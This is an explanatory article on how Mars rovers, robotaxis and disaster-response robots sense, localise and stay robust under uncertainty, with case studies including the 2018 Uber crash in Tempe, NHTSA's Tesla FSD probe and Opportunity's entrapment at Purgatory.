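# Robustness of AI Systems in Unpredictable Environments: Mars Rovers, Self-Driving Cars and Disaster-Response Robots

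## What robustness means on Mars, on the road and in a disaster zone

Mars rovers, driverless taxis and disaster-response robots all operate in places their designers could not fully describe in advance, but stopping has very different consequences for each. If a rover's software cannot establish that the ground ahead is safe, the rover can stop and wait a day while engineers on Earth look at its pictures. A car in a live freeway lane cannot do this, because the traffic behind it keeps coming. A robot that stops inside a collapsed building may block the only way in.

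Robustness is the ability of a machine to keep performing acceptably, or to fail harmlessly, when conditions differ from those its designers planned and tested for. A machine can be good at one of these and poor at the other. A rover that halts at every odd-looking rock, for example, fails harmlessly but makes no progress. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance, and governments have begun to do this for road vehicles. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That standard is of no use on Mars, where nobody drives, and of little use in rubble that no human could enter.

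### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty comes from noisy measurement. Every sensor returns the true value plus some error. If the errors are random and independent of one another, software can reduce them by averaging. The mean of n readings has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the typical error of a single reading, so averaging a hundred readings reduces the error tenfold. Averaging does little against a disturbance that can push many readings the same way at once, such as electromagnetic interference. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes a small drone at the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii whose compass and motion sensor suffered such interference. The drone changed direction at random, and the pilot had to work harder to steer it.

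Incomplete knowledge of the surroundings is a different problem, because sensors can work perfectly and still miss important facts. On its climb out of Jezero Crater, NASA's Perseverance rover came to a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that the planning team had expected to be simple. It looked like ground that both Perseverance and the older Curiosity rover had crossed before. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that the soil was far less cohesive than expected and gave the wheels very little grip, so many drives ended in faults. Sharper pictures would probably not have shown how poorly the soil held together, which the team learned by driving on it. Self-driving cars face the same problem when a truck hides whatever is behind it, or when yesterday's map shows a lane that a work crew closed this morning.

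Machines also encounter events that nobody listed in advance. After the same climb, Perseverance's steering motors began to trip a fault check on easy ground, where engineers would not expect the wheels to meet much resistance. The team eventually traced the trouble to a side effect of motor settings it had changed to prevent another fault. The check caught the problem because it responds to motor current that stays high over several consecutive samples, whatever the reason. Designers cannot write a rule for an event they have not thought of, so they usually have the machine monitor a few quantities that go wrong in many different events and stop when one of them does.

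### The limits of what a machine was built for

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or trained on and the data it receives in use. Let x be what the sensors deliver and y the fact that matters, for instance whether the ground will hold. The data follow a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. On the loose slope, P(y | x) changed because ground that looked familiar in the images behaved differently. Higher up, Perseverance crossed a 75-metre stretch so bland that its visual odometry (software that estimates motion by tracking features between successive camera images) regularly failed to find anything to track. There P(x) had changed, but the ground was firm. A program that flags unusual images would probably have raised an alarm on the firm stretch but not on the loose slope, where the rover was slipping.

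Shift also affects the people around a robot. Murphy lists five things that can depart from routine on a job: the robot, its mission, the robot's workspace, the humans, and the humans' workspace. At Kilauea, one drone hovered and did not climb to its working height because its settings still included an altitude limit that had been sensible for an earlier flight in the continental United States.

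The standard way to limit shift for road vehicles is to specify where they may drive. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Those limits are its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and places for which its makers intend it. An operator can narrow the domain when something goes wrong. In a 2026 recall letter, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, recorded that the robotaxi company Waymo had tightened its weather-related constraints and updated its maps as a stopgap while it developed a permanent remedy. A regulator can also narrow the domain. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company then halted freeway driving across the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving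 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

An ODD protects people only if a person or some software notices when the vehicle is about to leave it. The same strip of asphalt can be inside the ODD when a freeway lane is open and outside it when the lane is closed. Some of the noticing also has to happen outside the driving software itself, because the new UN rules leave the choice of destination and route outside the driving task, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT. Rovers have a rough equivalent of an ODD in the limits that engineers set for them, such as how much the wheels may slip. It is hard to write an ODD for disaster robots, since nobody knows beforehand which building will fall, or how.

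When a vehicle cannot complete a trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which BSI's vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The reasons it gives for ending a trip this way include mechanical breakdown, a failure of the ADS and departure from the ODD. The word "minimal" suggests more than a reduced risk, and a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance for the UN rules, which expects the vehicle to be at a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights, but leaves open how it gets there. A car stopped in the middle lane fits that description as well as one on the hard shoulder, although it puts other road users in more danger. In December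 2025 the industry issued a more detailed taxonomy of stops for driverless vehicles, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025).

Even a well-chosen stop can do harm if a thousand cars make it at once. In a common-cause failure, a single event or defect makes many units fail together. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each is stuck for one thousandth of the year, or about nine hours. If they get stuck for unrelated reasons, the city has on average one stuck car at any moment and hardly ever more than five. If one shared cause accounts for all nine hours, the yearly average is still one car, but all 1,000 are stuck during the same nine hours and could block ambulances. An average failure rate can't distinguish between these two cases.

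Something of this kind happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars there stopped at intersections during a blackout that knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks. Waymo had planned for dead signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops, but it said the scale of the outage kept some of them stopped longer than usual. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, disputed that this was a rare case, saying, "California loses power all the time." Her point applies beyond California, since an event that designers didn't plan for may still have been easy to foresee.

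Shared software also creates common causes of failure. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that 4,488 vehicles were under recall, which was the whole fleet. An advantage of shared software is that one good correction can reach every car.

### The loop that all three machines run

Under the different bodies there is a common cycle: sense, locate, plan, act, monitor, ask for help.

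1. **Sense.** Cameras, laser scanners or other instruments produce readings, and software (or a person watching a screen) turns them into an account of what is nearby.
2. **Locate.** The machine's position is estimated relative to those surroundings and to a map, if there is one.
3. **Plan.** Software or an operator picks a path or a manoeuvre.
4. **Act.** Commands go to the motors, the steering and the brakes.
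5. **Monitor.** The machine compares what happened with what the command should have produced.
6. **Ask for help.** If the two differ by too much, or if no plan passes the checks, the machine stops or contacts a human.

Perseverance maps the ground with a pair of cameras and tracks its position by visual odometry. Its planning software then looks for a path that avoids hazards and keepout zones, which are areas that human planners have marked off in advance. During the drive, software checks slip, the share of the commanded distance that the rover fails to cover. If the command is for ten metres and the rover moves four, slip is 60 per cent. Too much slip ends the drive, and engineers take over when the data reach them. A robotaxi repeats the same cycle many times a second and can request help in the middle of a trip. According to Axios, remote staff then advise the car but do not take over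 its controls. With most disaster robots, a human is involved from the start and does much of the locating, planning and monitoring by watching the robot's video.

An error in one part of this loop can affect the others. Keepout zones are marked on a map, so if the estimate of the rover's position is five metres out, the planner will avoid harmless ground five metres from the hazard, even though the planner itself is working correctly. Monitoring has a similar weakness. Perseverance gets its slip figure from visual odometry, so on ground with few visual features it can lose track of its position and lose its warning of slip at the same time, which is a common-cause failure within a single machine.

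### How the settings compare

The three settings differ most in timing and in how much operating experience the machines have. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so nobody can steer a rover live. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) driven without a human driver through June 2026, some ten million times the distance Perseverance had covered by December 2025. The entries for delay and decision time below are orders of magnitude.

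| | Mars rover | Robotaxi | Disaster-response robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | About 3 to 22 minutes each way | Usually under a second; no contact if the network fails | Usually under a second by radio or cable, until the link breaks |
| Time available to decide | Hours to days | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Seconds to minutes, with lives possibly depending on the mission's pace |
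| Who can be hurt | Nobody; the mission is at stake | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars | Survivors, rescuers, sometimes the operators |
| Whether stopping is safe | Nearly always | Depends on the place and on how many cars stop | Depends on the place; may block access, and a drone has to land |
| Possibility of repair | None by hand; new software and settings only | Tow truck, depot, software update | Between missions, if the crew can get the robot back |
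| Units in service | Two NASA rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance | 4,488 at Waymo, according to Rivers | No overall count; Murphy took four models of drone to Kilauea |
| Amount of operating data | 42.3 km for Perseverance, as Maimone and colleagues report | 271.3 million miles at Waymo | 30 disasters since 2001 for Murphy's group |

The value of the machine itself differs greatly across the three columns. Nobody can replace Perseverance, so nearly every precaution on board protects the rover. Murphy considers a drone over a lava field expendable, because losing it costs relatively little money and the flight may help get civilians out safely. Robustness in a disaster may therefore mean sending a robot where it will probably not survive, provided the loss does not endanger anyone or block the route.

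### How much of it is AI

The systems called "AI" here differ widely in how much they rely on machine learning. Perseverance uses mostly classical algorithms. Engineers wrote down the geometry for measuring the ground and the rules for choosing a path, and people set the limits by hand. The rover has still driven over 90 per cent of its distance autonomously, so a machine can have a great deal of autonomy with very little machine learning. Robotaxis depend on large neural networks, trained on huge collections of driving data, to recognise road users and predict what they will do next. The amount of data in the table partly explains the difference. Forty-odd kilometres from one rover is little data for training a large model, and a wrong guess could end the mission.

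Disaster robots, by contrast, are mostly under human control. Some drones fly mapping patterns by themselves while a person supervises. But Murphy argues that many missions exist to give people a live presence in a place they cannot enter, and that no advance in autonomy would remove the human from those missions.

These choices affect how each machine fails and how easily the fault can be repaired. When a hand-set limit is wrong, as with the drone that failed to climb, someone can find and change it. A learned model has no single number to correct, so its developers have to retrain it or put checks around it, then test the new version for new faults. Human control also causes failures. Murphy attributes more than half of failed disaster-robot deployments to human error.

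## How robots recognise terrain, obstacles and people in unfamiliar conditions

In sensing, the first step of the loop, a robot has to establish what is nearby, how far away it is and whether it is likely to move. Mars rovers, robotaxis and disaster robots use different sensors for this, and every sensor works badly in some conditions.

### From sensor readings to distances

Perseverance measures distance with pairs of cameras. Maki (2020) lists 23 cameras on the mission, 19 of them on the rover. The navigation pair sits on the mast, with 42.4 centimetres between the two cameras. Because of that spacing, a rock appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images. Software looks for the same rock in both images and measures the shift in pixels, which engineers call the disparity. With focal length f (in pixels), camera spacing B and disparity d, the distance is

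Z = f · B / d

If the software gets the match wrong by a small amount Δd, the error in depth is approximately

ΔZ = Z² · Δd / (f · B)

The navigation cameras have a focal length of 19.1 millimetres, or about 2,980 pixels, since each pixel is 6.4 micrometres wide. If the matching error is a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 2 centimetres at 10 metres, 8 centimetres at 20 metres and 2 metres at 100 metres.

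The error grows with the square of the distance because the disparity of far-off objects hardly changes as they move further away. A rock 10 metres away has a disparity of about 126 pixels, and moving it back one metre changes that by more than 11 pixels. At 100 metres the disparity is under 13 pixels, and another metre changes it by about an eighth of a pixel, which is less than the matching error. Setting the cameras further apart would reduce the error at long range, but their views would differ more and some nearby objects would appear in only one of them. Shrinking the images to save computing time increases the error. If software merges blocks of four by four pixels, a quarter-pixel error in the smaller image equals a whole pixel in the original, and the error at 10 metres rises to 8 centimetres. Smooth sand may have no distinctive features to match.

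Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it needs no matching between images. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres, whether the target is 10 metres away or 100. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures an object's closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works in darkness and through most fog and dust, but its resolution is coarse, so it may not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they can detect a warm person in complete darkness. However, a single thermal camera does not measure distance, and a person lying on ground as warm as their skin is hard to detect.

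### Combining uncertain readings in a grid map

Since any one reading may be wrong, many robots divide their surroundings into square cells and store, for each cell, the probability p that something occupies it. The software usually stores this as log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), because Bayes' rule then turns into addition. If a cell starts at 50 per cent, its log-odds are zero, and each new reading adds a term:

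L(new) = L(old) + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of an obstacle based on the latest reading alone. If a lidar echo from a cell gives q = 0.7, each echo adds 0.85 to the log-odds. After three echoes the total is 2.54, which corresponds to a probability of 93 per cent. If a fourth pulse then passes through the cell, giving q = 0.3, it subtracts 0.85 and the probability falls to 84 per cent.

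As with averaging, the readings have to be independent. Ten echoes from one drifting dust cloud would push the cell to 99.98 per cent, even though they all repeat the same error. Designers therefore often cap the log-odds so that a few later readings can clear the cell again. On rough ground, the cells may store heights instead, which software uses to calculate slopes and steps.

A grid map records that a space is occupied, but not by what. That is mostly enough on Mars, where the rocks don't move. A robotaxi also has to identify the object to predict where it will be, because a cyclist will have moved three seconds later and a parked van will not.

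### What a learned detector returns

For each object it finds, the neural network in a robotaxi typically computes a raw score zᵢ for every class on a fixed list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier uses softmax to choose between three classes: vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle. It labels an object with raw scores of 11, 9 and 9 a vehicle, with a probability of 79 per cent. An object with raw scores of 1, −1 and −1 resembles none of the three very much, but it gets the same label and probability because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A mattress lying on the road must also receive one of the three labels, and the probability given for that label may be high.

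Many detectors can avoid assigning an object to a known class, for example by labelling it as background or by reporting nothing when its score is below a minimum. An unfamiliar object may then go unreported. The probabilities that detectors assign to each class also tend to become less reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data, because developers check them on data similar to the training data. Engineers can add monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, or a class called "other", but such a class only helps if the rest of the software responds sensibly to it.

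### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

In 2018 an Uber test car failed in this way. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the failure in unusual detail. Uber changed the software within the year.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under software control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had a human operator at the wheel and was approaching her at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). It carried a lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars reaching up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras, and its data showed no sensor failure.

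| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
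| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown begins |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, as if the object had just appeared. This happened repeatedly as the woman walked across the road. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. It could assign a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

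When the software did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a second design decision delayed the response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, without alerting the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact.

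A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car would have had just enough room to stop if the software had kept her tracking history and predicted her path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, a situation the designers had left out.

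Uber's revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision, though the company was testing its own fix on a case it already knew. The fault was still clear, because radar had detected the woman in good time and the software did not make use of the detection. The same gap between detection and response occurs when a robotaxi detects flood water and drives into it.

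### The dispute over cameras, lidar and radar

Both sides of the long-running debate about which sensors a self-driving car needs can cite data from the Tempe crash. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while she becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before. However, the car hit her despite having a full range of sensors.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, relies on cameras alone. The argument for this is that people drive by sight and that road signs, signals and lane markings are designed to be seen, so the hard part is interpreting the images. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, which allows a huge fleet to collect examples of rare events. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concluded that FSD can react safely to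 any strange scenario. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that extra sensors create conflicts, because the software has to choose between them when they disagree.

One such conflict arose in Uber's self-driving cars. Volvo built the cars with an emergency-braking system, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two companies' systems. After the crash, the companies resolved this conflict by changing the frequencies and setting which commands took priority.

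Waymo and others who combine cameras, lidar and radar argue that the three fail in different conditions. If a camera misses one stopped car in 100 and a radar misses one in 50, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same car only once in 5,000. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit, because heavy rain affects cameras and lidar together, and one faulty program can spoil the readings of all three. More sensors can also cause more false alarms if the car brakes whenever any one of them reports an obstacle. The two sides disagree about whether software can combine the sensors well enough to keep the benefit without braking unnecessarily.

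The best public evidence on cameras alone comes from an unfinished US investigation into Tesla's FSD. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

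NHTSA has counted nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began updating its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

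According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a capability it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance from glare. Better use of the light that reaches the sensor could plausibly help against glare if the pixels have not saturated, but it cannot recover light that fog or dust has scattered away. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description and test results by 12 August. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. The inquiry was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it after a crash on 13 October.

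These findings count against Tesla's broader claims, such as Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", but they don't show that cameras can never be enough. The crash rate can't be calculated from nine crashes without a figure for the miles driven in poor visibility, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The agency also hasn't shown that radar would have prevented any of the nine. It alleges a narrower defect, that the system fails to recognise when its cameras have stopped giving useful pictures. In a supervised car, the driver needs warning in time to take over. In a driverless car, the software would have to notice the problem and stop safely by itself.

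### Dust, smoke and darkness

Disaster robots often work in conditions that a robotaxi company would exclude from its operational design domain (ODD). Dust and smoke scatter light, so an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance x, as exp(−βx), where β measures how thick the cloud is. If the contrast drops to 2 per cent at 10 metres, which is about the limit of visibility, it is still about 14 per cent at 5 metres. Lidar is affected more because its light must travel to the object and back. For an object 5 metres away, the pulse crosses 10 metres of dust, and only about 2 per cent of the light survives. The particles also reflect some of the pulse, and a grid map may register these echoes as a wall.

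Thermal cameras often work better in smoke than ordinary cameras because the infrared waves they detect are longer than most smoke particles are wide. Dust from broken concrete has much larger grains, which block more infrared. Radar passes through both but seldom gives enough detail to tell a person from a pile of debris. In the dark, an ordinary camera needs a lamp, but a lamp mounted beside the lens lights up the dust in front of the camera, as headlights do in fog.

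People are also harder to recognise in rubble. A detector trained on upright pedestrians in daylight may fail on a survivor who is lying down, half buried and the same grey as the concrete. A thermal camera cannot help if rubble covers the survivor's skin. This is one reason a human often watches the video, although dust obscures the human's view too.

### Judging building damage from the air

After a hurricane or an earthquake, responders need to know which buildings are damaged. Learned models can sort thousands of buildings by damage using aerial images. Because the next disaster is never in the training data, this task is a good one for studying distribution shift.

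Two collections of labelled images are central to this work. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the xBD dataset covers 850,736 buildings in satellite pictures from before and after 19 events, and CRASAR-U-DROIDs covers 21,716 buildings in drone pictures taken after disasters in the United States. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the drone pictures came from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue's missions at ten disasters. They form 52 orthomosaics, maps stitched together from many overlapping photographs, with 67.13 billion pixels in total.

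How well a model will do in the next disaster depends more on the number of disasters in its training data than on the number of buildings. Houses hit by the same storm share the weather, the building style and often the satellite pass, so a model can learn little from ten thousand of them about an earthquake elsewhere. xBD covers 19 disasters and the drone collection covers ten, six of which are hurricanes.

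Even in familiar disasters, models that assess building damage are less accurate for some levels of damage than others. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On the xBD dataset, its baseline model scored 95 for undamaged buildings and 87 for destroyed ones, but only 73 for major damage and 57 for minor damage. Performance dropped significantly when models trained on xBD were tested on images of flooding in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida and an earthquake in Turkey, none of which are in xBD. Changes to the training method recovered part of the loss. Models trained only on the Pakistan floods generalised less well than models trained on xBD, which is larger and has a wider mix of disasters. For the flood-trained models, the best combination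 of changes raised the overall F1 score on xBD by 9.56 per cent.

A model can also reach the right answer for a reason that fails elsewhere. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) examines models that assess damage to a building from its surroundings. This is partly legitimate in a flood, because the labelling scale counts a building with water around it as damaged. But a tornado can flatten one house and leave the next one standing, and a model that relies on the neighbourhood may get both wrong. In the terms used earlier, P(y | x) has changed, because the same wrecked street is now weaker evidence about the condition of each house on it.

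To test for such failures, researchers have to hold out whole disasters. If they split the buildings at random, houses from one street end up in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the scores. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) tested on the Joplin tornado after removing the Moore and Tuscaloosa tornadoes from xBD, so the 14 events left for initial training included no tornadoes. It also tested on a volcanic eruption and a wildfire, but for those the initial training events did include others of the same type. In each case, 80 per cent of the target disaster's data was also set aside for training, so the test measures how well a model adapts once pictures of the new disaster are available, which is easier than working on the first pictures to arrive.

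Drones and satellites also record different amounts of detail. The satellite images in xBD have pixels 30 to 80 centimetres wide. In *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), a drone map made after Hurricane Laura has pixels about 4 centimetres wide, so one half-metre satellite pixel covers the same ground as roughly 150 drone pixels. The labelling scale counts visible cracks and missing pieces of roof as minor damage, much of which is too small to see from orbit. People who label the same house from the two kinds of image may therefore disagree, which is the subject of *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025). When they do, a model's score depends partly on whose labels count as correct. In a new disaster, a response team would benefit from checking a few dozen local buildings on foot before relying on the model for the rest.

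## How robots keep track of their position and detect slipping

A robot can use a map of obstacles only if it knows its own position on the map. Satellite positioning such as GPS gives cars and drones their approximate position outdoors, but the signals do not reach tunnels or the inside of a collapsed building, and Mars has no such satellites. In those places a robot has to work out its position by tracking its own movements or recognising its surroundings.

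### Dead reckoning

Dead reckoning adds up every small movement since the last known position. Sensors in a rover's motors count the turns of the wheels, and each turn should carry the rover forward by one wheel circumference. Gyroscopes track the heading. If the rover travels a distance d on a heading θ, its estimated position changes by

Δx = d · cos θ, Δy = d · sin θ

Errors in d and θ accumulate because nothing later in the calculation corrects them. Suppose a rover drives 100 metres in one-metre steps. If each step is wrong by about 1 centimetre at random, the errors partly cancel and the total error is about 10 centimetres. If the software counts every step 1 centimetre too long, the total error is a full metre. A heading that is one degree off puts the rover 1.7 metres to one side over the same distance.

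The largest errors come from wheels that turn without gripping. Early in the mission of NASA's Opportunity rover, which landed on Mars in 2004, its wheels turned far enough on sandy ground to move it 3.2 metres, but it covered only 1.6, SpaceNews reported. Later that year, Opportunity drove 19 metres uphill and across a slope. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, reports that it ended nearly 5 metres from the position calculated from its wheels and gyroscopes alone.

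Accelerometers do not depend on grip, but software has to add up their readings twice to get from acceleration to position. A constant acceleration error b therefore causes a position error of ½ · b · t² after a time t. With an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the position estimate is off by 18 metres after a minute.

### Visual odometry, step by step

Visual odometry measures motion against the ground itself, so spinning wheels do not mislead it. On Spirit and Opportunity it worked as follows.

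1. **Pick features.** Software searches a pair of stereo images for small patches that it can easily find again, such as the corners of rocks. It takes the strongest patch from each cell of a grid, so that the features are spread across the picture.
2. **Locate them.** It matches each patch between the left and right images and calculates its position in three dimensions from the disparity.
3. **Match them after a move.** The rover drives up to 75 centimetres and takes a second pair of images. The wheel count gives a rough idea of where each feature should now appear, and the software searches around that point.
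4. **Reject mismatches.** Two similar stones are easy to confuse. Since the ground is rigid, the distances between features should not change, and the software drops features that break this rule. It then picks a few of the remaining features at random, say six, works out the motion they imply and counts how many others agree with it, for example to within half a pixel. After many repeats, it keeps the features that agree with the best-supported motion.
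5. **Solve for the motion.** If pᵢ and qᵢ are the positions of feature i before and after the move, the software finds the rotation R and shift T that make the differences qᵢ − (R · pᵢ + T) as small as possible overall. Features with uncertain positions, such as distant ones, count for less.

The random picks in step 4 work even when many matches are wrong. If 30 per cent are wrong, a random set of six matches is entirely correct about 12 per cent of the time. After 50 picks, the chance that at least one set was entirely correct is 99.8 per cent.

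In a test on Earth, engineers drove a copy of the rover 2.45 metres over rocks. The position estimate from wheels and gyroscopes was off by more than 10 per cent after 1.4 metres, but with visual odometry the error at the end was under 1 per cent. If the visual odometry software finds too few features, it makes no correction and keeps the estimate from the wheels. On Mars it occasionally produced a wrong correction, so engineers limited the size of the corrections it could accept.

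Visual odometry works best when combined with inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers). The gyroscopes on Spirit and Opportunity usually drifted by less than three degrees an hour, so the team relied on them for heading and used the cameras to correct position. Other systems blend all the estimates in a Kalman filter, which weights each one by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the wheels measure 1.00 metre with an error of 20 centimetres and the cameras measure 0.70 metres with an error of 2 centimetres, the blend is 0.703 metres. Helmick, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2006), in *Slip-Compensated Path Following for Planetary Exploration Rovers*, used such a filter to keep a test rover on its path while it slipped. The method depends on realistic values for σ. If σ for the wheels is set to 1 centimetre when they are spinning in sand, the blend will be badly wrong.

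Spirit and Opportunity could not use visual odometry all the time because their 20-megahertz processors needed nearly three minutes for each step, which limited the rovers to around 10 metres an hour. Their drivers mostly used it on steep slopes and on short drives near obstacles, and had the rovers drive without it elsewhere.

### Slip limits, Purgatory and Troy

Slip is 1 − (measured distance / commanded distance), with the measured distance coming from visual odometry. Suppose engineers plan a 50-metre drive with a check every 10 metres and a slip limit of 30 per cent. If visual odometry measures 6 metres of progress after the first 10 metres of wheel motion, slip is 40 per cent, so the software cancels the rest of the drive and the rover waits for instructions. A slip of 100 per cent means no progress. Spirit once recorded 125 per cent on a slope of more than 25 degrees because it was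 sliding backwards.

Opportunity had no such check on 26 April 2005, when it drove blind into a sand ripple that the team later named Purgatory. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres on open ground but left tracks only 2 metres long. *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), an account by the rover's operator, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that the wheels had dug in more than 10 centimetres deep. To free the rover, engineers commanded about 2 metres of driving at a time and used visual odometry to measure how far it moved. The smooth sand had too few features to track, but the rover's wheel marks provided enough. Slip stayed around 99 per cent for weeks, and the rover took 39 sols to get free.

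From then on, Opportunity stopped after every 5 metres of blind driving on sand and used visual odometry to measure its progress over a 20-centimetre step. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that this check ended a planned 45-metre drive after the first 5 metres in October 2005, because slip had reached 44.5 per cent, above the 40 per cent limit. One wheel had already sunk about 5 centimetres, because slip limits stop a rover only after its wheels have begun to dig. Opportunity backed out onto rock two sols later. In May 2006 it partly buried its wheels again. It ended the drive by itself, and the mission's chief scientist told The Planetary Society that the situation was not as bad as at Purgatory.

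Spirit got permanently stuck in spring 2009, when its wheels broke through a thin crust into loose sand at a place the team called Troy. It had been dragging its right front wheel since that wheel's motor failed in 2006, and another wheel stopped working during the attempts to free the rover. NASA stopped trying to drive Spirit out in January 2010 and received its last signal that March. Visual odometry could measure how little the rover moved, but the cameras could not detect the soft sand under the crust.

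NASA gave Perseverance enough computing power to check for slip almost everywhere. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that a second computer with a specialised chip processes the images in milliseconds while the wheels turn. This lets the rover average about 92 metres an hour in its autonomous mode. By December 2025 it had used visual odometry for over 99 per cent of its driving. Maimone and colleagues put the success rate at 99.83 per cent in their account of the climb out of Jezero Crater.

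Engineers still have to choose a slip limit high enough that the rover doesn't stop on ground it could have crossed, but low enough that the wheels are unlikely to dig in. On the loose slope below the crater rim, the team raised Perseverance's limit above 50 per cent so that the rover could keep climbing. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 per cent on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to reach.

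### Ingenuity's last flight

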